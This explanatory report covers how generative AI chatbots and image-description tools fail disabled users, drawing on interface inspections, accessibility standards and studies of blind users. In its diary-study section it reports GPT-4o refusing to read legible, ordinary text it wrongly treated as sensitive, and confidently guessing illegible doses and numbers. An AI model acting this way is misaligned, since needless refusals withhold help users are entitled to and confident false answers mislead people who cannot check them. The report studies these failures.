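# Accessibility Risks of Generative AI Tools for People with Disabilities, and Why They Are Overlooked

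## How disabled people use chatbots and image tools, and where access can fail

Generative AI tools write text, or create or describe images, on request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Others generate pictures from written descriptions, and apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI describe photographs or read print aloud for blind people. Accessibility means that disabled people can use a product, either directly or through the hardware and software they already rely on. An accessibility risk arises when some disabled people cannot use a tool, or when it misleads them in a way that another user would notice.

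About 1.3 billion people, or one in six, live with a significant disability, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Disability* (2023). That figure covers every kind of disability, and many of these people use chatbots without difficulty. The risks fall mainly on people who are blind or have low vision, who have difficulty reading, remembering or concentrating, or who have limited use of their hands.

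### Ways of operating a computer

*Tools and Techniques*, a guide from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, distinguishes assistive technology from adaptive strategies. Assistive technology is hardware or software that a disabled person uses to operate a device, while adaptive strategies are techniques such as enlarging text or slowing down the mouse. Many people use both.

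A screen reader turns what is on the screen into speech or braille one item at a time, so its users need ways to skip. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from July and August 2026, 67.8% of respondents said that on a long page they go through the headings first, while 9.7% start by reading the page through. Only 41.4% of self-described beginners start with the headings. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, did not control who answered, so the exact shares may not hold for all screen reader users. Users do much of their skipping with single keys. In JAWS, a widely used screen reader for Windows, "b" jumps to the next button and "e" to the next text box. These keys work in a reading mode. When the user is typing in a box, pressing "b" types the letter instead, and a novice can easily lose track of which mode is on.

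Some people can see the screen but cannot use a mouse. They press Tab to move from one link or button to the next and Enter to activate it, and a visible outline shows them where they are. W3C's *Physical in Diverse Abilities and Barriers* notes that some of them press keys one after another, so for shortcuts that need several keys at once they rely on "sticky keys", a setting that holds the first key down. People with very little movement may use a switch, a single control worked by a foot, a shoulder or the breath. Typically, software highlights the items on the screen in turn and the user activates the switch when the right one comes up, so every unnecessary button on a page slows the user down.

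Voice control lets people use speech instead of a keyboard to dictate text and give commands such as "click send email". W3C's *Input* explains that for these commands to work, the button's name in the code has to match the words on the screen. If a button shows only an icon, the user has to guess its name.

People with low vision often magnify the screen, so they see only a small part of it at a time. They navigate by visual cues, which W3C's *Interaction* recommends placing in prominent areas of the page. They can easily miss a notice that appears outside the magnified part.

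For people with dyslexia, intellectual disabilities, dementia or attention disorders, the text itself is often the barrier. W3C's *Cognitive and learning in Diverse Abilities and Barriers* lists long unbroken passages, complex sentences, unusual words and metaphors as barriers. Reading assistants can help by changing the font and spacing, hiding sidebars, linking hard words to a glossary or highlighting each phrase as a voice reads it out. W3C's *Presentation* also recommends simplified summaries. Text that is "easy-to-read" in the strict sense is also reviewed by people with intellectual disabilities before publication.

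### What the code has to supply

All of these techniques depend on information that the page's developers put into its code. A screen reader can list headings for the user to jump to, but only if the code marks them as headings, not if they are just set in large bold type. A label gives a control a name, so that the user hears "Send, button" instead of "button". Keyboard focus is the point on the page that will receive the next keystroke. Keyboard users lose their place when the code moves focus somewhere unexpected, and they can't use a control that focus can't reach.

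Standard web elements already give assistive technology most of this information. Chatbot developers often build their own controls from generic page containers, which provide none of it, so they have to add it by hand. They do this with ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of code attributes that can identify a container as a button or indicate that a menu is open to a screen reader. ARIA changes only what assistive technology announces, so WebAIM stresses that a custom control must also respond to the keyboard.

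ARIA matters most where a page changes while the user is on it, as a chatbot's page constantly does. A status message is a notice, such as "generating a response", that reports progress, waiting, success or an error without moving the user's focus. If the developer gives the notice the right ARIA role, a screen reader can speak it while the user stays in place. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* counts the notice "18 results returned" after a search as a status message, but not the list of results. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer probably falls outside the definition, even though it is what the user is waiting for. The rule applies only to status messages that a page displays, so a chatbot that shows nothing while it works does not break it. W3C also warns against making a page so "chatty" that constant announcements get in the user's way. Chatbots usually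 show their answers piece by piece as the model produces them, so a developer has to decide how much of that text the screen reader should speak, and when.

The status message rule is one of the testable criteria in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which W3C publishes and which, as W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* makes explicit, apply to AI web interfaces. The criteria have three levels, each of which includes the one below:

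- Level A is the minimum, and covers the most basic barriers.
- Level AA adds further criteria and is the usual target; the UK's Department for Education, for example, requires it of its own products.
- Level AAA is the most demanding.

The levels in W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2* are at best a rough guide to severity. According to a W3C explanation that Lionel Wolberger quoted on a W3C mailing list, the working group weighed several factors together when it assigned criteria to levels. It considered whether assistive technology would fail altogether if a page missed the criterion, whether all content could meet it, whether a developer could learn the skill in a week, how far it would limit the design, and whether users had a workaround. A barrier can therefore be placed at a higher level partly because it is hard to remove. Under WCAG 2, providers are responsible for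 their own claims to meet a level, and W3C does not verify them.

### One exchange with a chatbot

A sighted person using a mouse probably does not notice the separate steps involved in asking a chatbot what a letter from the tax office means. They see the text box, click on it, type a question, attach a photo of the letter and press the send button. A moving symbol shows that the system is working. When the answer appears, they skim it, look back at the letter to check the date and amount, and click a small icon to copy the useful paragraph into an email.

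A screen reader user has to carry out each step of using a chatbot separately. *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025) examined these steps in ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Three blind experts, each with more than 20 years of JAWS use, and two sighted experts wrote a prompt, read the response, asked for more detail, went back through the responses and copied one.

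Users could easily find the input box at first, because all four tools (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) placed the focus there when they opened. To return to it after reading an answer, they had to know a screen reader command. ChatGPT's page triggered an announcement that a response was on its way, but Copilot's did not, so during a long wait users could not tell whether anything was happening. ChatGPT's and Copilot's answers were then read out automatically. With Gemini, the screen reader announced only that Gemini had responded, and users had to find the text themselves. In three of the tools, users could jump between answers by heading, but in Perplexity one expert resorted to searching the page for the word "Response". Copying was awkward in all four tools because the buttons had names like "Copy" that didn't indicate which answer they belonged to, and Gemini's were inside a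 "More options" menu.

Leporini and colleagues still judged all four tools generally usable. Their evidence comes from a handful of very experienced people, so it probably understates the trouble a beginner would have. It includes no timings, and it covers the 2025 interfaces, which the companies may since have changed.

The study did not cover checking the tool's answers, which is where the tax letter becomes a problem. The blind user photographed the letter because they could not read it. They may notice if an answer contradicts itself, but they cannot look at the page to see whether the amount is right.

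A person who reads with difficulty may find the text box easily, but knowing what to type is harder. The user has to turn "I don't understand this letter" into a question, spell it well enough, and recognise words such as "prompt", which Leporini and colleagues thought might be unfamiliar to less experienced users. Text that moves as it appears can be distracting, and the answer may be longer than the letter. Unlike with a printed page, the user can ask for a simpler version, but they have to think of doing so and write a second request. To check the simpler version, they would have to compare it with the original, which they could not follow.

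People who cannot use a mouse can usually read and judge a chatbot's answer as well as anyone, but typing the question with a mouth stick or a switch may take minutes. A time limit or a lost draft therefore harms them more than it would a fast typist. Dictation is quicker for those whose speech the software recognises. Leporini and colleagues found that users could reach every control in the four tools with the Tab key and activate it with Enter. This meets the basic requirement, but reaching a control can still mean tabbing past many others. With voice control, "click copy" is ambiguous in a long conversation because every answer has its own copy button.

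### Controls, request and answer

Access to chatbots and image tools can fail at the controls, when the user makes a request, or in the answer. Problems with the controls, such as unlabelled buttons and updates that screen readers don't announce, affect users on all kinds of websites. Developers know how to fix them, and WCAG has criteria for most of these problems.

An ordinary web form lets the user pick from a set of choices, but a chatbot user has to put the request into their own words. This favours people who write or speak easily. A blind person who wants an image tool to describe an object must first take a usable photograph of something they cannot see, and anyone who wants a picture from an image generator has to describe its appearance in words. A badly framed photo or an unclear question can produce an answer that sounds complete, so the user has no reason to suspect a problem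 with what they sent.

Generative tools differ most from the ordinary web in how they produce answers. Before a web page goes live, its publisher can inspect it, add a written description to each image and ask disabled people to try it out. A chatbot writes its answer only when a user asks, and may word it differently the next time. The company can test samples of answers and adjust the model, but nobody checks each answer before it reaches the user. The answer may be in a form the user cannot follow, such as a dense block of text, a diagram without a description or a table that makes no sense when read aloud cell by cell. It may also contain a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact.

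All users of these tools are exposed to hallucination, but some disabled users are less able to catch it. A sighted person who asks for a caption can compare it with the photo, but a blind person who asks what the photo shows has only the description, and a wrong description sounds as fluent as a right one. They can take another picture, ask a second tool or ask a sighted person. Each of these takes time, and the last gives up some of the independence that made the tool attractive. Asking the same model again is weak evidence, since it may repeat the mistake. e-include, an undated guidance site on accessibility, raises a similar concern about machine-simplified text, which has not been through the review that easy-to-read text gets. It says that in a benefits letter or a contract "a confident wrong simplification is worse than the original". The site offers no data for this, and a reader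 who could not understand the original at all may reasonably disagree. Automatic video captions have long contained errors that deaf viewers could not check against the audio, and chatbots extend this problem to almost any subject.

Respondents to the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey of 1,735 US adults, summarised in *The AI Quagmire*, reported errors as serious as a misread medication label. Giving up the tools is often no solution, because many disabled people use them for access they do not get elsewhere. In the WebAIM survey, 60.1% of respondents said they commonly use AI to generate image descriptions. *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 disabled people in the United States, 17 of whom had used generative AI. Many participants were sceptical of the tools but kept using them out of necessity. The paper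 counts checking answers, paying for the tools and handing over personal data as parts of an "accessibility tax", the extra burden that disabled people bear to get the same access as others. With only 20 participants, most of them already users, the study cannot show how common this reluctant reliance is.

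## Inspections of chatbot and image-generator interfaces

In an inspection, a few testers check a product for barriers without recruiting users to try it. The method is cheap enough to cover dozens of tools at once. Testers mainly examine the controls, checking, for example, whether a button has a name and whether the keyboard can reach it. They do not usually judge whether a chatbot's answers are true or easy to follow.

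### How inspectors work

Most inspections start with an automated scanner, a program that loads a page and compares its code with a set of rules. WebAIM's WAVE and Google's Lighthouse are two of the best known. Scanners are good at checking things with a clear yes-or-no answer, such as whether an image has any alt text or whether a text box has a label.

Contrast is the clearest case, because the rule is a calculation. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* sets a minimum ratio of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, and 3 to 1 for large text. The rule also covers the hint inside an empty text box, such as "Ask anything", which designers often set in pale grey. W3C's *Technique G18* gives the formula. For a hint in the grey #999999 on a white background, it works like this:

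1. In #999999, red, green and blue all have the value 153 out of 255, which is 0.6.
2. The formula converts each value to a scale that matches the amount of light: ((0.6 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 = 0.319.
3. It then adds up the three colours as 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue. The weights add up to 1, so the relative luminance of this grey is also 0.319. White has a relative luminance of 1.
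4. The contrast ratio is (1 + 0.05) / (0.319 + 0.05), or about 2.85 to 1.

The hint fails the contrast requirement, and it would fail even in large type. The darker grey #767676 passes at 4.54 to 1, but the slightly lighter #777777 fails at 4.48 because W3C does not allow rounding up to the 4.5 threshold. W3C set that threshold by multiplying the 3 to 1 that older standards recommend for people with normal sight by 1.5. The increase makes up for the contrast sensitivity lost by people with 20/40 vision, a typical level of sight at about age 80. People with 20/80 vision need about 7 to 1, which WCAG requires only at level AAA, so text that passes at level AA can still be too faint for them.

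After the scan, inspectors often read the code. The browser's developer tools show the name, role and state that each control passes to assistive technology, which can explain a warning or show that it is a false alarm. Reading the code also covers parts that the scanner skipped. *Third-Party Chatbots and Accessibility* (Deacon, 2026) describes audits of the chat windows that companies buy and add to their websites. These windows are often in iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages, and many scanners do not check the contents of iframes.

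Finally, the inspector uses the product with a keyboard and a screen reader. Deacon counts how many times a user has to press Tab to reach the button that opens the chat, tries both Enter and Space on it, and says "click open chat" to a voice control program. Deacon then opens the chat window, tracks the keyboard focus, and repeats the test with at least two combinations of screen reader and browser. Inspectors use these tests to find replies that the screen reader doesn't announce and focus traps, where keyboard focus enters the chat window and cannot leave it.

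Hands-on testing depends on the tester, who may miss problems or mistake a personal habit for a general one. Leporini and colleagues cite earlier research in which several evaluators working independently did better than one, and using a screen reader reduced false alarms.

### Twenty-six creative AI systems

The widest of the 2025 inspections, *The Accessibility Landscape of Co-Creative AI Systems* (Preston and Rezwana, 2025), covered 26 free web-based tools: twelve image generators, five music generators, four writing tools, three chatbots, a drawing tool and a coding assistant. Preston and Rezwana scanned up to ten pages or features of each tool with WAVE, then tested the tool by hand with the keyboard and NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows. Several of the tools are old demonstrations, such as Google's Magic Sketchpad, so the sample is weak evidence about the tools that most people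 use now.

In 20 of the 26 systems, the testers found several buttons or functions that did not work from the keyboard. They could not use the drawing buttons in Image to Image, the animation buttons in TopoSketch or the navigation in AIVA, a music generator. Runway ML's home page and EarSketch's code editor had focus traps. Only EarSketch had a skip link, which lets keyboard users jump past the menus at the top of a page.

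Preston and Rezwana also report that buttons without a name make up over 80% of the errors in chatbots. WAVE found 40 errors in ChatGPT, three in Meta AI and two in Gemini. Of these 45 errors, 37 (82%) were nameless buttons, but all 37 were in ChatGPT, so the figure reflects one product. Those 37 errors may also come from fewer separate mistakes, because WAVE counts every occurrence. One nameless icon that appears next to each past conversation, for example, would add an error every time.

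They also state that chatbots had the highest number of severe violations, meaning failures at level A. Chatbots actually had the highest proportion of any group, with 43 of the 45 errors in the three chatbots at level A. The image generator Artbreeder alone had 306 level A errors.

### Descriptions of generated images

Preston and Rezwana gave the image generators the prompt "Create me an image of a dog" and checked what a screen reader user would hear about the result. The alt text was "dog" or "generated image" on Krea.AI and Artbreeder, and "Thumbnail" on Stable Diffusion. WAVE counted no missing alt text on Krea.AI or Stable Diffusion because the images did have alt text, and a scanner cannot detect that "dog" is useless to someone who has just asked for a dog. That person still does not know the breed, the background or whether the dog has four legs, and has no basis for choosing between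 two versions.

The problem starts with the models. *From Provenance to Aberrations* (Das, Fiannaca, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leading image models did not produce alt text with their images. In the study, people who make AI images and screen reader users evaluated alt text from several sources. The paper also discusses the benefits and drawbacks of reusing the prompt as alt text. Reusing it takes no extra work, but the prompt records what the user asked for, and the image may be different.

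Adobe's image generator Firefly used to repeat the user's prompt as the image description. Adobe Research's *Adobe Firefly's alt text* (2026) announced in June that Firefly now writes a detailed description of each image it generates or edits. For a prompt about a mushroom in a forest in the Pacific Northwest, the alt text mentioned damp moss, a pinecone, ferns and a fallen cedar branch. Josh Myers-Dean, who led the work, explained that blind and low-vision users need to know whether an image is faithful to their prompt.

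This is an improvement on "dog", and it came after the 2025 inspection, so Preston and Rezwana's findings on alt text may be out of date for other generators too. But Adobe Research gives no figures on how often the descriptions are right. An inspector can find out only by comparing the images with their descriptions.

### Four chatbots and a scanner that passed them

Leporini and colleagues inspected fewer tools than Preston and Rezwana, but in more depth. Their experts' path through one exchange with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity appears above. The table lists the four features that mattered most to that path.

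| Tool | Announces that it is working | Reads the answer aloud | Headings between turns | Copy button says which answer it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copilot | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini | Yes | No, only that it has responded | Yes, with the text of the question | No, and it is inside a menu |
| Perplexity | Sometimes | No | No | No |

None of the tools did well on everything. Gemini's headings were the most useful because each one contained the user's question, while ChatGPT's and Copilot's only named the speaker, as in "You said".

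Even when an inspection finds that a tool reads its answers aloud, the feature is not always an advantage. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) covers blind programmers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that reads its answers aloud. One liked hearing the result without any extra step. Another wanted only a sound cue, because long passages are hard to understand when read aloud without a break. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a user of the JAWS screen reader described hearing a chatbot's answer but being unable to find it on the page to copy it. Participants in the same study said that accessibility had improved a great deal over time.

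Lighthouse gave all four tools accessibility scores above 90%, although the experts had complaints about every one. The score is a weighted average of automated checks of whether the code follows accessibility rules, so a page can score highly and still take a blind user a long time to get through.

Leporini and colleagues ran the scanners on each tool's main page. Scripts build much of that page while it is open, which makes it hard for a scanner to interpret. Lighthouse gave few warnings, and many of them concerned elements that were not visible. A bigger limitation is that a chatbot's main page contains no conversation yet. Silktide, which sells accessibility scanning, notes that the reply does not exist when a scanner loads the page.

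An automated scan of a page full of answers would help only a little. It would pass ten buttons called "Copy" because each has a name. It would miss Copilot's silence while it worked, because there is nothing in the code to flag. It would also miss how many keys a user has to press to get back to an answer, because no rule limits the number.

WAVE's results were worse than Lighthouse's for the same pages. It detected form fields without labels in every tool except Gemini, and graphical buttons without a text alternative in ChatGPT and Perplexity. The experts also encountered some of these faults. In ChatGPT, the screen reader found the file-upload button twice, first without a name and then with one. Preston and Rezwana's scan also found nameless buttons in ChatGPT, so this fault was probably real. WAVE also found that all four tools used ARIA widely and correctly, which made up for much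 of the missing structure.

Scanners can also seem to contradict each other. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a systematic review, includes a comparison of ChatGPT with Google's Bard, as Gemini was then called. Bard passed the AChecker scanner but had 26 ARIA "issues" in WAVE, while ChatGPT failed AChecker but had no ARIA issues in WAVE. Part of the contradiction may come from a misreading, because WAVE's ARIA figure counts all the ARIA attributes on a page, whether or not they are wrong. Bard's 26 may therefore not be faults.

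The two 2025 studies also appear to disagree about keyboard access. Leporini and colleagues could reach every control with Tab and activate it with Enter, while Preston and Rezwana found functions that did not work with a keyboard in 20 of their 26 systems. This is probably mainly because they tested different products. Only ChatGPT and Gemini are in both studies, and none of the keyboard failures that Preston and Rezwana describe is in a chatbot. A chatbot's main page is mostly a text box, buttons and a menu, and browsers already provide keyboard support for standard versions of these. In a drawing tool, the user drags a pointer, so the developer has to design a keyboard alternative. Preston and Rezwana also opened up to ten pages or features of each tool, which gave them more chances to find faults.

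### Audits before and after 2025

Inspectors started checking chatbots soon after the tools became popular. In a November 2023 talk, *Accessibility of AI Interfaces*, McKnight (2023) reported fairly minor problems in Bard and Bing and moderate ones in ChatGPT. Most of the other tools had faults that made them unusable for some people. Most of the faults were basic coding errors, such as missing labels and no visible focus outline. McKnight assumed that companies had released the tools too hastily.

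The largest early audit, by Acosta-Vargas, Salvador-Acosta and colleagues (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Web Accessibility* covers a random sample of 50 tools from a list on the website of Synthesia, which makes AI video software. The team ran WAVE on each tool's first page, and experts then reviewed the tools by hand against 26 points from WCAG 2.2. Excluding contrast errors, WAVE found 0 to 76 errors per tool, including 3 for ChatGPT, 4 for Gemini and 16 for Perplexity.

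The results of the manual review are hard to use because the paper contradicts itself about what they mean. It presents the total for each point as the number of tools that met it, but elsewhere analyses the review in terms of errors. For text alternatives, the total is 3, but the discussion puts compliance at 100%. For status messages, the total is 34 out of 50 tools, or 68%, but the discussion gives 34%. It is unclear whether those 34 tools handled status messages well or badly.

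The WAVE counts are clearer, but comparing them with the 2025 figures does not show a trend. ChatGPT had 3 errors in Acosta-Vargas and colleagues' scan and 40 in Preston and Rezwana's. Changes to ChatGPT may explain some of the increase, but the first scan covered only one page, while the second covered up to ten pages or features. Magic Sketchpad, a simple demonstration, had 25 errors in the first scan and 23 in the second, with 7 contrast errors each time. WAVE therefore seems consistent when the page stays the same, and the counts seem to differ mainly because of what the researchers scanned.

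More recent inspections have tended to cover one or two products. In *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai*, a developer who publishes as wiscer (2026) tested the web version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude with the screen reader NVDA in March 2026. NVDA did not announce when an answer was finished, so the user had to keep going back to check. The "More Options" menu next to each past chat also opened silently. The most serious fault was that NVDA could read the heading of the keyboard shortcuts window but not the shortcuts.

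The developer makes a browser extension that fixes faults like these, so they have a reason to find them, but the article gives the exact versions of the browser and screen reader, so others can repeat the test. Below the article, Anouk Radix, a blind NVDA user, described nearly the opposite problem, in which the screen reader kept repeating unfinished text while Claude was still writing its answer. Claude's page may have changed between the two tests. Deacon finds both faults in audits of customer-service chatbots, where some announce nothing and others read out the whole conversation after every reply.

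In *Accessibility Fairness Practices in AI Applications for People with Disabilities*, a master's thesis at San José State University, Gross (2026) examined ChatGPT and Gemini in Gmail using scanning, manual testing and user tests. Gross argues that current technical standards do not fit generative AI well enough and proposes an additional framework for it. Companies also inspect their own products. Google's *Gemini Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025) lists manual, automated and assistive technology tests among its methods.

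An inspection is valid only for the version tested. In July 2026, for example, blind users were discussing new faults in ChatGPT in a forum thread called *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*.

Developers can fix many of these faults with ordinary web techniques. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat page made for a study with blind and low-vision people, which the team tested and revised with their blind co-author. The page announces "AI is thinking" and reads out each reply when it arrives. Every message has a heading, with different levels for the user and the assistant. Users keep their place when new content appears. These features match most of the columns in the table above, though they were probably easier to build and maintain because the page does far less than a commercial chatbot.

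### Login puzzles

Users may have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, before they can use a chatbot. Silktide describes organisations adding this requirement on top of any problems the chatbot already has. Inspections can easily miss this step. Leporini and colleagues, for example, tested all four tools as registered users who had already logged in.

W3C's draft note *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) explains which users CAPTCHAs can block. The traditional puzzle is an image of distorted letters, which a screen reader cannot read. Developers cannot solve this with alt text, because it would also give bots the answer. The distortion makes the letters hard to read for people with low vision, dyslexia or other learning disabilities. Other puzzles rely on arithmetic, which can stop people with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects work with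 numbers.

Some websites offer a recording of spoken letters or words instead. It does not help people who are both deaf and blind, and it is often hard even for people who hear well, because it is also distorted. Listeners cannot study a recording for as long as they need, as they could a picture, and many websites play a completely new one if the listener asks to hear it again. The recording can also overlap with a screen reader's voice. W3C cites research in which users did better when they could control the recording without leaving the text box.

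WCAG makes an exception for CAPTCHAs, which a website may use if the code identifies them as CAPTCHAs and the site offers another version that relies on a different sense. A login page with a picture puzzle and an audio puzzle can therefore pass an inspection, although a deafblind person can solve neither and someone with a cognitive disability may fail both.

The puzzles have also become worse at keeping software out. W3C's note describes a University of Maryland study in which Google's speech recognition service solved Google's audio puzzle 90% of the time. Some newer systems check for bots without asking the user to do anything, which removes the barrier, but W3C warns that some of them collect a lot of personal data. W3C's account of these systems needs updating. In December 2025 Sajka (2025), one of the note's editors, told colleagues on a W3C mailing list that the group still considered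 the note open for editing but had found nobody able to advise on the current state of the technology.

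## Tests and diaries of AI image description by blind users

An inspector can confirm that a screen reader reads a description aloud, but checking the description's accuracy requires comparing it with the photo. Researchers do this with test images or with photos that blind people take in daily life. Their results suggest that the tools now describe a photo's general content well but are much less reliable on details such as a flavour or a dose.

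### How a model answers a question about a photo

Apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI send the user's photo and question to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model's vision encoder converts small patches of the photo into numbers that represent their contents. A language model uses these numbers and the question to write the answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. Each new word is a likely continuation given the photo, the question and the words already written.

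AI models can fill gaps in a photo by guessing. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, describe a photo of a packet of Tide Pods laundry detergent with part of the name out of the frame. Two of the four models they tested still named it correctly. Another photo showed a blue 12-pack of Sprite Zero, which one model called Dr Pepper Zero and the other three called Pepsi Zero. The wording of the answers doesn't show which guesses were correct.

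Photos taken by blind people often leave more missing details for a model to fill in, because the label may be partly out of the frame, upside down, out of focus or badly lit. Blur makes small print unreadable first, so a large logo may be legible when the flavour or strength is not. Garg and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 46% of 265 photos of medicine packaging taken by people with visual impairments were legible. They also suspect that the models were trained mostly on sharp pictures.

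When a tool's answer is almost right, the error is especially hard to notice for someone who cannot see the packaging. One person surveyed by Garg and colleagues described a tool that identified canned pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband was allergic, and feeling the can would not have revealed the mistake. Invented details can also mislead users. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly used a table as a landmark but also mentioned a wet floor sign that was not in the picture. A refusal is less useful than a correct answer, but it at least lets the user know to try something else.

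### Naming products from imperfect photos

In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind or low-vision adults in the United States who already used AI tools to describe images. They recruited through mailing lists, including those of two national blindness organisations, and more than 80% of respondents had a university degree, so the answers come from fairly committed users.

Most of these users relied on AI alone for simple jobs at home. About two-thirds (68.6%) would usually use only AI to read a food label, 64% to identify an unknown item, and 45% to read a medicine label, although several tools warn against that last use. When safety mattered most, 53.5% leaned towards human help, as did 54.7% when looking for a product in a shop. When privacy mattered most, 55.8% would mostly use only AI, often because they would be embarrassed to discuss something personal with a real person.

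Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part, and 62.8% of all respondents usually needed two or three attempts. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an item into view, and Be My AI comments on a photo after it is taken. But only six respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo had failed. Some complained that Be My AI could tell them a photo was unclear without explaining whether to change the light, position or angle.

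Respondents most often reported missing details, such as the shade of a lipstick. They reported wrong captions less often and completely invented ones least often. This order may partly reflect which errors they could notice, since a missing shade is more obvious than a wrong one. More than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

In the second part of the study, Garg and colleagues tested models on photos from VizWiz, a collection of pictures that blind people took to get help with everyday visual questions. They kept only photos that at least three of five crowd workers could describe. Four researchers then labelled each product with its type, brand and variety, for example "soup, Campbell's, low sodium", and searched online when they were unsure. They dropped any photo whose product they could not identify with confidence. This left 729 clear photos and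 1,130 with at least one flaw.

The researchers gave every photo to GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B. They marked all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written each one. A caption counted as correct only if it got the type, brand and variety right. Automatic scores mostly compare wording, so "Diet Coke" could score well for a can of Coke Zero.

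| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.4% | 95.9% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| One flaw | 460 | 83.0% | 78.5% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.3% | 66.4% | 35.7% | 27.9% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 44.1% | 36.4% |

GPT-4.1 failed on about one in 60 clear photos and one in four flawed photos, although sighted people had been able to identify every product in the flawed ones. In slides for the study, Garg and colleagues show a Pillsbury cake mix that GPT-4.1 described as frozen lasagne and Gemini described as dry cat food.

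Blur reduced accuracy the most overall. Among photos with a single flaw, GPT-4.1 named 78.3% of products correctly when the photo was blurred, 84.0% when it was badly framed and 89.1% when it was rotated. However, bad framing reduced Gemini's accuracy most, and rotation reduced Molmo's most. The team could not estimate the effect of poor lighting because it was the main flaw in too few photos.

Garg and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the captions together and found that blur cut the odds of a correct answer by 87.8%, bad framing by 83.7% and rotation by 80%. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and they fall faster than accuracy does when accuracy starts near 100%. In the version fitted to GPT-4.1 alone, the odds are about 56 to 1 for a clear photo (about 98% accuracy) and just under 4 to 1 for a blurred one (79%).

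A second flaw in a photo usually lowered accuracy further, though by less than it would have alone. Small changes to a photo could also make a large difference. The models misidentified a blurred and rotated box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was out of the frame, but identified it correctly in a nearly identical photo that showed the whole letter.

Rounded labels had no significant effect, although respondents had complained about cans and bottles. These findings are compatible because the test covered only product identification, while respondents also wanted to read the instructions on the bottle. The researchers could not reliably mark ingredient lists or expiry dates.

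The test left out photos that people could not identify, so the figures probably overstate how well the tools perform. Other factors may have had the opposite effect. VizWiz dates from 2010, so many of its photos probably come from older phone cameras, and the prompt's instruction to avoid vague language may have encouraged guessing. Llama and Molmo also ran in a compressed form that may have slightly reduced their accuracy.

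### Two weeks with VisionPal

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of what 20 blind and low-vision people asked when they chose the photo and the question themselves. Each participant used an app called VisionPal for two weeks between October and December 2024. VisionPal worked much like Seeing AI. The user took a photo, GPT-4o returned a one-sentence description, and the user could then ask questions. After each use, participants answered a short survey about their satisfaction and trust.

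The participants made 551 entries and completed a survey for 446 of them. Their most common goals were to identify something (about 21% of use) and to read text, numbers or graphics (about 14%). Two-thirds of the use was in homes. One participant asked how sighted people would see his clay sculptures, and another photographed boxes while preparing to move house. A Paralympic athlete on a treadmill used the app to check that her guide dog was still nearby.

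The researchers found no hallucination in 91.8% of the descriptions. In the team's earlier diary study, which used an older kind of captioning model, only 32% of descriptions received the top score, although the scoring was slightly different.

Follow-up questions went much less well. Participants asked 626, and the researchers judged that the photo contained enough information to answer 549. Of these 549 questions:

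- GPT-4o answered 311 (56.6%) correctly.
- It answered 35 (6.4%) with correct but incomplete information.
- It gave 122 answers (22.2%) that were partly or wholly false.
- It refused to answer 59 (10.8%).
- It ignored the other 22 (4%) or returned nothing because of a technical failure.

Questions about text were the most common and the hardest. Of the 156 text questions, 34.6% got a partly or wholly false answer and 17.9% got a refusal. The errors were often a single wrong number, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose given as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. When participants asked about visible features such as colour, 77.1% of the answers were correct.

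In most refusals to read text, the model could probably read it but treated it as sensitive. These refusals were inconsistent. The app read one participant a letter with details of his salary but would not read another's mail. When text was illegible, GPT-4o guessed and gave a confident answer instead of refusing.

### Satisfaction and correctness

Participants rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average, up from 2.76 in the earlier study, and their trust at 3.76. Satisfaction was 4 or 5 in 325 (73%) of the 446 completed surveys, and 1 or 2 in only 31 (7%). Yet 22.2% of the answers to follow-up questions contained false information.

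These percentages are not directly comparable, because participants rated the whole entry, including a first description that was usually right, and asked no questions in about a third of entries. Some gap between the percentages would remain even if participants had caught every error.

The low scores suggest that participants missed some errors, because these scores often came from people who had another way to find out that the app was wrong. One participant gave the lowest satisfaction score after a wrong seat number caused confusion on a plane. Another asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, and the app said it had none, but a friend could see it. A participant who got a wrong dose from the app and never found out would have had no reason to give a low score. One woman gradually stopped checking the app's answers as it kept being right.

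All 20 participants were experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app's answers alone. Beginners might ask simpler questions or trust the answers more.

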